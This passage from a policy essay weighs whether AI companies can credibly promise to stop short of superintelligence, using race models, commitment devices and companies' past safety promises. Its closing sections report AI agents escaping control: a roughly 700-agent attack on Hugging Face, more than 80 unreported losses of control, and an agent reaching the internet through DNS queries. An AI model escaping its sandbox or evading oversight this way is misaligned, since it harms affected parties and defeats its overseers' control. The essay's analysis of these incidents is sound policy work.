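or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Take *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, *e* = 1, so that a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of 0.5 and disaster has a probability of 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

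Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams at maximum enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team gives up as much safety as it must to stay ahead. This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems, because the teams choose only once and can't respond to each other, so none of them could use the information to keep a bargain.

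In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can observe and respond to each other. Each firm advances until it decides to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the profit from going further. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

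They then suppose that each firm suspects the other would never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also means a firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped first. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. Companies might therefore do better to agree on a date to stop together than to wait for one to stop first, although they must still trust each other enough to stop without proof.

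*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the best AI model is ahead of it. If that risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research no matter how long each can hide its progress. At intermediate levels of risk, they may either race or keep pace, but keeping pace lasts only if they can't hide their progress for too long. This is close to the pattern in the two-company game. The paper also finds that a leader already far ahead of safety research will keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up. A ceiling should therefore be easier to keep if companies adopt it early.

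*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs taking AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It estimates that if the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. A voluntary pledge to go at the slower pace wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up. A racing lab would accept another month's delay only if it prevented 33 times as much danger as the three labs would require if they decided together.

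If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction from the common rule, but 18 percentage points is a lot for one company. Most of the fall follows from Gan's assumption that each of the three labs produces a third of the danger, so a lab that nearly stops removes most of its share. The 75% is also an input, taken from the AI Futures Project. With 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference. Gan also set the strength of that competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so we can't use the model to find out whether competition is that strong.

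Experimental evidence suggests that beliefs about risk may matter less than the theory implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where unsafe development was faster and had higher immediate payoffs but built up a personal risk. They set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, but did not find the difference they had predicted between these groups. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe choices better than the maximum risk did.

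According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, the race has a prize of 100 and the accumulated risk can affect only whoever is ahead. Executives might take a 90% risk more seriously than the participants did, because they could lose a company or their lives rather than points in an experiment. But if executives, like the participants, respond mainly to what their rivals do, a visible slowdown by one company may influence the others more than a frightening risk estimate.

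### What real companies change

Most of these models have two or three players, but the assurance game can show how many rivals a company can have and still keep its promise. At a 20% risk, a company keeps its promise if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that no rival will cross. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its own promise, the chance that none will cross is 59% with five rivals but falls to 43%, just below the threshold, with eight.

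More competitors can also make each one race harder. In Gan's main calculation, each lab spends 11% of its computing power on research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. If every new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down instead, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan worked out.

Investors affect both the prize and the company's patience. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. A chief executive who fears dismissal will care less about payoffs several years away. If a leader with a *d* of 0.95 expects a 12% chance of losing the job each period, and doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards, the effective *d* is about 0.84.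 At that value, the promise with four-period detection fails even with no chance of a permanent lead.

Some investments weaken the pressure to compete. Google and Amazon both own part of Anthropic while developing their own models, so they would share in its success. In Armstrong and his co-authors' terms, this lowers their enmity towards Anthropic and should make them a little less desperate to beat it, but it doesn't lower their enmity towards rivals in which they have no stake.

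The models also treat each company as a single player, but hundreds of employees would know about a large secret training run. If many would resign over a breach, crossing becomes less profitable, and those who join rivals take some of the company's lead with them. A company that holds may also lose staff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* notes that several prominent safety researchers left leading labs in 2024, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety. OpenAI carried on without them. Staff who tell outsiders about a breach can do more than staff who only leave, because they reduce *k*, but they need to be free to speak.

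## Ways a company can bind itself

Promising to stop short of superintelligence is easy, so a company that wants rivals to believe its promise has to change what it would gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in governments and ordinary businesses.

### What the theory predicts

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their own options. One of his examples is a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim promises not to, but will have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each can expose the other. He also pointed out that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because nobody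 would lend money to a company they couldn't sue.

On Schelling's account, an AI company that promises to stop short of superintelligence should expect little trust unless it makes itself unable to break the promise or gives someone else the power to punish it for doing so.

Oliver Williamson applied similar reasoning to business deals in *Credible Commitments* (1983). He used the word "hostage" for anything valuable that one side would lose by breaking a deal. A hostage discourages cheating, and a company's offer of one is evidence that it means to keep its word, because a company that does so expects to get the hostage back. Williamson also warned that the holder may invent a reason to keep the hostage. A king who must hand over one of two daughters he loves equally should therefore send the one his rival would less like to keep. An AI company should likewise pledge something that matters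 a great deal to itself and very little to the holder.

The political scientist James Fearon compared two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they expose themselves to a penalty, such as the anger of voters, that applies only if they go back on their word. They sink costs when they spend something now that they can't recover. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands. For a company, this result favours accepting penalties for a future breach over making sacrifices today.

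*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies these ideas to powerful AI. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, and concludes that sunk costs are a poor way to do so. A government with aggressive plans would incur the same costs, because it gains even more than a peaceful one from looking harmless until it acts.

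AI companies face the same difficulty. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that its leaders care about safety. But a company that secretly meant to cross a ceiling might also accept a short delay if this persuaded rivals to slow down. A delay that has ended also does nothing to make crossing less attractive.

Tying hands works better in principle, but Patell and Guest see two problems. Penalties that look enormous today may seem trivial to whoever owns a very powerful AI system. A company's intentions can also change, because new leaders take over or the existing leaders change their minds when power comes within reach. A company that has just sold shares to the public should worry about this, since its owners can change every day.

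### Charter clauses and public benefit status

A company could write a limit on how capable its AI systems can be into its charter, the legal document that creates the company and sets its purposes. (The 2018 OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles, not a charter in this legal sense.) In Delaware, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are incorporated, a shareholder or the state's attorney general could then ask a court to stop a training run that the charter forbids.

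The board and a majority of the shareholders' votes can normally amend a charter clause that forbids building superintelligence, and the shareholders would profit from building it. A company could make the clause harder to amend by giving an outsider a special share and requiring that person's consent to any change, but the promise would then depend on that person's willingness to keep refusing.

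OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors legal cover to turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it hardly constrains a board that doesn't want to, because directors meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested and reach a decision that some sensible person could approve. Such a board could argue that building superintelligence first serves the public benefit in its charter.

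Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, so a determined investor could bring a case against Anthropic. A simple majority of votes can end a company's benefit status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Musk's AI company, then called xAI, had dropped its benefit status by May 2024, and few people outside the company had noticed.

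### Control by a nonprofit or a trust

A company can give control to a nonprofit, so that people who are not supposed to want the profit decide whether to stop. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had negotiated the terms for months. In September 2025, they wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission mandated safety, which would be "required and enforced by our respective offices" (letter summarised in MLex, 2025).

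The conditions they obtained are fairly strong as written. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can order protective measures, including halting a model's release. But the conditions don't specify a capability level at which the company must stop training models or stop using them to develop their successors.

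The Foundation could also decide not to act. When the new structure began, nearly all of its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Most of the Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI, so if the company broke its commitment and succeeded, the Foundation would be much richer and could give away more. If the Foundation did nothing, the attorneys general would have to step in, but they have limited staff and must eventually face voters.

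Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids a financial conflict of interest because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A special class of shares lets them choose a majority of the board, which makes it harder for investors to replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a replacement at OpenAI. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also don't approve training runs, so they would probably learn of a breach after it had begun and then need time to replace the board.

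### Contracts

A company could promise a customer, an investor or a supplier that it will stay below the ceiling, and agree to pay or lose something if it doesn't. Shareholders can't cancel a contract by voting. But the two parties can change it whenever both want to, so the promise binds the company only if the other party would want it kept.

Most of the obvious partners would not punish a company for breaking its commitment. Customers want better models, shareholders want the profit, and a chip supplier would be punishing its best buyer. A lender is more promising, because it gets the same interest however well the company does but may lose everything if the company collapses. A loan agreement could require immediate repayment if the company crossed the ceiling. But a company about to gain $100 billion could find another lender.

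At least one contract of this kind has existed. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, and Suleyman has said that it also limited how much computation Microsoft could use to train a model. OpenAI had a strong reason to enforce the agreement, because it didn't want its main investor to become a competitor. The two companies then dropped the ban in a wider renegotiation, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team within weeks. So a contract can impose a capability ceiling, and a rival is well suited to enforce it. But a rival can also agree to lift the ceiling in exchange for something else, and a contract between rivals raises the problems with competition law.

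### How large a bond would have to be

Instead of relying on a partner's motives, a company could deposit money with a third party and forfeit it for crossing. Let *G* be the company's gain from crossing and *q* the chance that outsiders detect it. A company that cares only about money will hold back if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × bond ≥ *G*, so the bond must be at least *G*/*q*.

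If crossing the line is worth $100 billion to a company and outsiders detect half of all breaches, the bond must be at least $200 billion to deter it. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so the company would have to deposit about four years of revenue at that rate, before paying for staff or computers.

| Chance of detection | Smallest sufficient bond for a $100 billion gain |
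|---|---|
| 90% | $111 billion |
| 50% | $200 billion |
| 25% | $400 billion |
| 10% | $1 trillion |

Better inspection is therefore much cheaper than a bigger bond. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% reduces the collateral the company must post by $200 billion.

Even a company that kept its promise would pay heavily. If it could earn five percentage points a year more by investing the money in its business than the bond earns, a $200 billion bond would cost it $10 billion a year. It could also lose the bond by mistake. If inspectors wrongly accused innocent companies 5% of the time, breaking the promise would raise the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points instead of 50. The bond would then have to rise to $222 billion ($100 billion/0.45), and an honest company should expect to lose about $11 billion of it.

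Shares might work better than cash, because their value rises with the prize. Suppose a company is worth $300 billion, would be worth $400 billion after crossing, and has pledged half its shares. Its owners would lose $200 billion if caught, which is just enough to deter them. But if crossing would double the company's value to $600 billion, the bond would need to be $600 billion and the pledged shares would be worth $300 billion. Shares therefore only partly solve the problem of a growing prize. Pledging them also goes against Williamson's advice, because a holder who stood to receive half of a company with superintelligence would have a strong reason to hope for a breach. A better design would cancel the forfeited shares and issue new ones to a charity the holder doesn't run.

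American contract law is another obstacle. Courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty that far exceeds the harm a breach causes, and this applies to bonds too. If a company crossed the ceiling and nothing bad happened, it could argue that nobody had lost $200 billion. A legislature could solve this by writing the bond into law.

Patell and Guest discuss a similar arrangement for governments, which they call escrow. They point out that if the holder returns the money on a fixed date, or when AI reaches a certain level, an untrustworthy government can wait until then and break its promise the next day. They propose instead pledging something the owner can keep using. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

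AI developers already rent much of their computing power from other firms, so a developer could agree to have those providers cut it off if an independent inspector found that it had breached its commitment. But the providers would lose revenue by doing so, and might therefore be reluctant to accept the inspector's finding.

### Staff, chips and the models themselves

A board can change a charter more easily than it can control employees. If most of a company's best researchers publicly promised to resign over a breach of its commitment, shareholders could not vote to release them from that promise. But each researcher could change their mind, and many own shares that would rise in value if the company went ahead.

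Staff may also use their power against restraint. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he was chief executive again within five days. The employees weren't responding to a capability ceiling, so we can't conclude that they would have opposed one, but the episode shows that a threat of mass resignation can be credible and can defeat a nonprofit board with full legal control.

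Giving up chips is closer to what Schelling had in mind, because a company can't train a large model without them. But if better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a company that gave up nine-tenths of its chips could train models as capable as before after about two years. It could also rent more chips at any time unless every supplier refused. In exchange for this delay, the company would lose chips it uses to serve customers and run safety research.

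A company might instead try to bind its models. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that refuse to help with forbidden projects and pass the refusal on to any successor they help to build. For a developer, this could mean a model that won't do research on anything above the ceiling. Nobody yet knows how to make a refusal that reliable, and anyone who has the model's weights can remove it with a little further training. Patell and Guest also warn that a model whose aims nobody can change is dangerous because its makers couldn't correct a mistake.

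### Laws that enforce published promises

If a company can't find a private party to enforce its commitment, the government may already be able to. Laws against deceptive business claims let officials sue a company for misleading people about its own conduct. American regulators have used these laws in privacy cases for years. Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy and accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order.

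These laws apply more easily to descriptions of the present than to promises about the future. If a company says it monitors every test and it doesn't, the statement is false. But a company that promises to stop at a ceiling and changes its mind three years later can reply that it was sincere when it made the promise.

California has partly closed this gap for AI. Since 1 January 2026, its SB 53 has applied to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how the developer defines and assesses dangerous capabilities, and to "comply with" it. A company that published a capability ceiling in its framework would therefore have a legal duty to keep to that ceiling.

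But the company writes the framework, and the law doesn't require a ceiling. A company can also change the framework by itself, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, it could remove its ceiling and start a training run the ceiling had forbidden weeks before telling the public.

The penalties are tiny compared with the potential gain. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. If a company stood to gain $100 billion and had a 50% chance of being caught, a court would have to find 200,000 violations for the fines alone to deter it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but even that would have required 20,000 violations.

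SB 53 may do more by protecting employees. It bars a developer from silencing or punishing safety staff who tell the authorities about a violation of the law, and breaking the company's own framework is a violation. If safety staff show that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Staff outside the safety teams can rely on California's general whistleblower law. So once a ceiling is in the framework, an employee who reveals a secret training run that exceeds it is reporting a breach of state law, which makes such a run more likely to be detected.

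New York's RAISE Act has similar terms but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. A company that breaks its own framework will face a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million before the legislature amended the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new state office will be able to demand further reports and publications, and this power may matter more than the fines. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

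Congress could undo all of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws, though it would also create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### California's suit against OpenAI

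On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission, over the attack on Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Much of the case concerns OpenAI's assurances. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. He also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. According to Xinhua, Bonta claims OpenAI admitted to investigators that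 it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. "We take misalignment seriously," he said (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the hack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office, which accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

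Pusateri is right that other developers have lost control of their agents, and Anthropic has reported cases of its own. But this doesn't answer the charge of deception, because a rival's failures wouldn't make OpenAI's statements accurate. The court has not yet ruled on any of it.

Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting some 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. At $2,500 each, a $200 billion deterrent would take 40 million violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants.

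He also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to. The amount surrendered would at least grow with the profits. But this remedy can't deter a breach by itself unless detection is certain, because a company that would be caught only half the time can still expect to profit.

The court orders that Bonta seeks could matter more than the money. A company can't rewrite a court order the way it can rewrite its own framework, and disobeying one is contempt of court. So a company that wanted to bind itself could settle a suit like this one by agreeing to an order with a named capability ceiling. If it later found good evidence that the ceiling was too low, it would have to persuade a judge, instead of just crossing the line and saying it had learned something. The judge would have no financial stake in the company, though they would need a lot of expert help.

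### Why liability rewards vague promises

A careful lawyer will recommend a vague promise over a specific one because it is harder to enforce, even though rivals learn almost nothing from it. Suppose one company publishes a promise to stop training if a model scores above 60% on a named test, and another promises to take appropriate measures if it judges a risk to be unacceptable. A prosecutor can use a test score to prove that the first company broke its promise. Proving that the second company did so would be nearly impossible, because it decides what is appropriate and unacceptable. Courts also tend to treat general boasts, such as a claim to put safety first, as sales talk that nobody should rely on.

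SB 53 has this problem despite its exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely promised too much can still be penalized. Higher fines would strengthen the temptation to be vague. Bonta's suit may have a similar effect on how companies describe their safety work, since they can easily delete the word "constant" from a sentence about oversight.

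Frank warnings carry a legal risk too. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same California law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). According to Claims Journal, they want a court to halt development of the most advanced models, and they rely partly on warnings by the companies' own leaders. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a suit in which Florida's attorney general alleges that marketing ChatGPT as safe is a deceptive trade practice. A company that reads both complaints might conclude that it is safest to say very little about danger or safety.

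The best remedy is for someone outside the company to decide how specific the promise must be. A law could require every large developer to name a ceiling, a test and a date, so that being precise would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. New York's new office might be able to take a small step towards this by using its power to demand further publications.

### Combining weak devices

None of these devices would restrain a company that expected to win a $100 billion prize. Patell and Guest similarly think that any single measure would probably be inadequate for a government, but that "layering several of them may be sufficient" to reassure an adversary. No country has tried this, so their judgement is based on theory. They are pessimistic about the hardest case, in which everyone is certain that the United States will get overwhelming power before anyone else, and think that solving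 it may require technical breakthroughs as well.

They are more hopeful when adversaries are unsure what the United States could do or would want to do, because the United States then has to raise their confidence only a little. The same applies to companies. In the two-company game with a 20% risk of disaster, a company holds back if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. A few weak devices that raised this estimate from 35% to 50% would change its decision, even though it would still see a 50% chance that the rival will cross.

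Combining commitment devices helps only if they can't all fail together. Suppose each of three devices has a 30% chance of stopping a breach. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). If the same board can disable all three, the chance stays at 30%. A charter clause, public benefit status and a trust that elects directors all work mainly through the board, so together they protect little better than the strongest one alone. A company would do better to combine one of them with a lender, a whistleblower policy and a court order, because it would then have to overcome several parties who don't answer to its directors.

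A court can punish a company for breaking a promise, which gives companies one advantage over the governments that Patell and Guest write about. A government can repudiate its promises, and no one may be strong enough to object. But the advantage lasts only while the state wants the company to keep its promise. A federal government that thought it was losing a race with China might tell a developer to cross its ceiling, and could offer it a contract that overrides SB 53.

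## How AI companies have kept their earlier promises

AI companies made most of their past promises without a bond, contract or court order to back them. They have kept some and dropped others, and a few of those promises faced the same pressures that a promise to stop short of superintelligence would face.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

The oldest of these promises, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is also the closest to a promise to stop. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety, so it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

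In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so it gave up very little by making the promise. Anthropic is now an obvious candidate for such a project. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, largely out of concern about safety, and its models are at least as capable as OpenAI's on some measures. OpenAI has continued to compete. It can say that the condition hasn't been met, because it decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, and it never has to step aside as long as it thinks it will get there first. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which is hard to do while giving way to someone else.

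In April 2026, Altman published new principles for OpenAI. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that they don't mention stepping aside for another developer, and that OpenAI was in close competition with Anthropic, which had a similar valuation of about $800 billion. The closest provision to the old clause is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with other AGI developers before going further, but this doesn't commit it to giving way to any of them.

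OpenAI hasn't formally withdrawn the clause, and it kept the Charter on its website after publishing the new principles, so outsiders can't tell whether the company still considers itself bound by the clause. In the new principles, Altman promised to be open about changes to them, but he didn't mention this change.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

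This promise was unusually specific about the amount, but OpenAI set no date by which the team would get its share, and outsiders could not see how the company divided up its chips. In May 2024, Fortune magazine, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

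The promise should have become easier to keep, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. For example, if the company's total computing power had tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% to about 7% after one year and 2% after two. OpenAI apparently fell short anyway, because other teams wanted the chips for products and more capable models.

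### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google made its pledge under pressure from its staff. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of uses the company would not pursue. The list included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

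Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was now a global competition for AI leadership. They believed democracies should win it, and said companies and governments should work together to support national security.

The pledge had lasted almost seven years, longer than most promises in this industry, and its terms were fairly clear. But Google could drop it without anyone's consent. Announcing the change was more honest than breaking the pledge in secret, though a rival that had turned down military work because Google did would have had no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares partly exempt only one chief executive, Hassabis, from their distrust. The pledge was Google's, not his, but his part in ending it suggests that even a fairly trustworthy leader may not hold a company to an old promise.

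### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the clearest promise to stop. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and said it would use this exception only in consultation with governments.

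The second version, in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but added a much broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate.

The first real test of the policy came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model with the stronger ASL-3 protections. That counts as a kept promise, but about a week earlier Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Greenblatt criticised the late change. Even if the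 change was sensible, a company that can relax a standard days before having to meet it will seldom need to pause.

In February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk and a list of safety measures it thought the whole industry should adopt.

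Anthropic had never announced a pause in training under the old rule. Its reason for dropping the rule was essentially the replacement argument, which it could have foreseen in 2023. But in 2023 it had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, and by 2026 it knew that they mostly hadn't. It had also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model was dangerous. By then it also had much more to lose by stopping, and outsiders can't tell whether that or what it had learned mattered more.

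In November, Amodei wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ceased to believe AI could be built safely. This is stricter than the February policy because it would apply even if Anthropic were behind its competitors. But it is one sentence in an essay, and the company has already withdrawn a more detailed promise.

Anthropic kept a different promise in the same week that it dropped this one. The Pentagon wanted it to remove its restrictions on using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic refused, and that President Trump then announced the federal government would stop working with the company. Desmarais adds that OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon the next day, and that some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest. Anthropic could hardly have counted on gaining those customers when it refused. The episode is good evidence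 that a company will sometimes give up major business to keep a limit. However, this was a limit on how customers use AI, and Anthropic could keep it without falling behind in capability.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Other developers have written exceptions like Anthropic's. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models are too dangerous to develop or release. OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

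Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Even the 2024 version, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, did not require Google to pause. If a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, Google said it would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

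These exceptions make the promises more honest, since a company under pressure from a careless rival probably would relax its safeguards. But they also let the least careful developer near the frontier weaken everyone else's rules. OpenAI could arguably use its exception already, because Zhipu released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards, though OpenAI hasn't said that it will. OpenAI's exception is better drafted than Google's because it requires OpenAI to announce any change and stay more careful than the rival. Google named no such conditions.

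### The 2023 White House commitments

Most of AI companies' other promises are about safety practices. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to protect model weights, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

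Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke each commitment into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

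The scores measure how much the public can confirm, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. A developer may guard its weights well but not disclose how, since details could help a thief. Some of the companies also didn't build frontier models, and several of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any available in 2023. A low score is still a problem when rivals need to rely on a promise. OpenAI's 83% is little help in predicting whether it would stop short of superintelligence, because none of the eight commitments limited capability.

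### When OpenAI stopped training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence that AI companies keep their safety promises. The company had promised to halt development if a model reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework before adequate safeguards were ready. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out this level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

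By then OpenAI had already stopped some training because of the attack on Hugging Face. It discovered the attack on 20 July and immediately suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. People often date that pause to August because OpenAI only announced it on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

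The second halt began after an agent working on an information-search task escaped on 20 September. The agent wasn't supposed to have internet access, but Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, and it also halted evaluations and any runs that used tools.

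| What OpenAI stopped | Stopped | Resumed | Public learned that work had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Late July | After two weeks | 18 August |
| Its largest reinforcement learning run | Late July or August | 28 August | 1 September |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 20 to 25 September | 1 October | 23 October |

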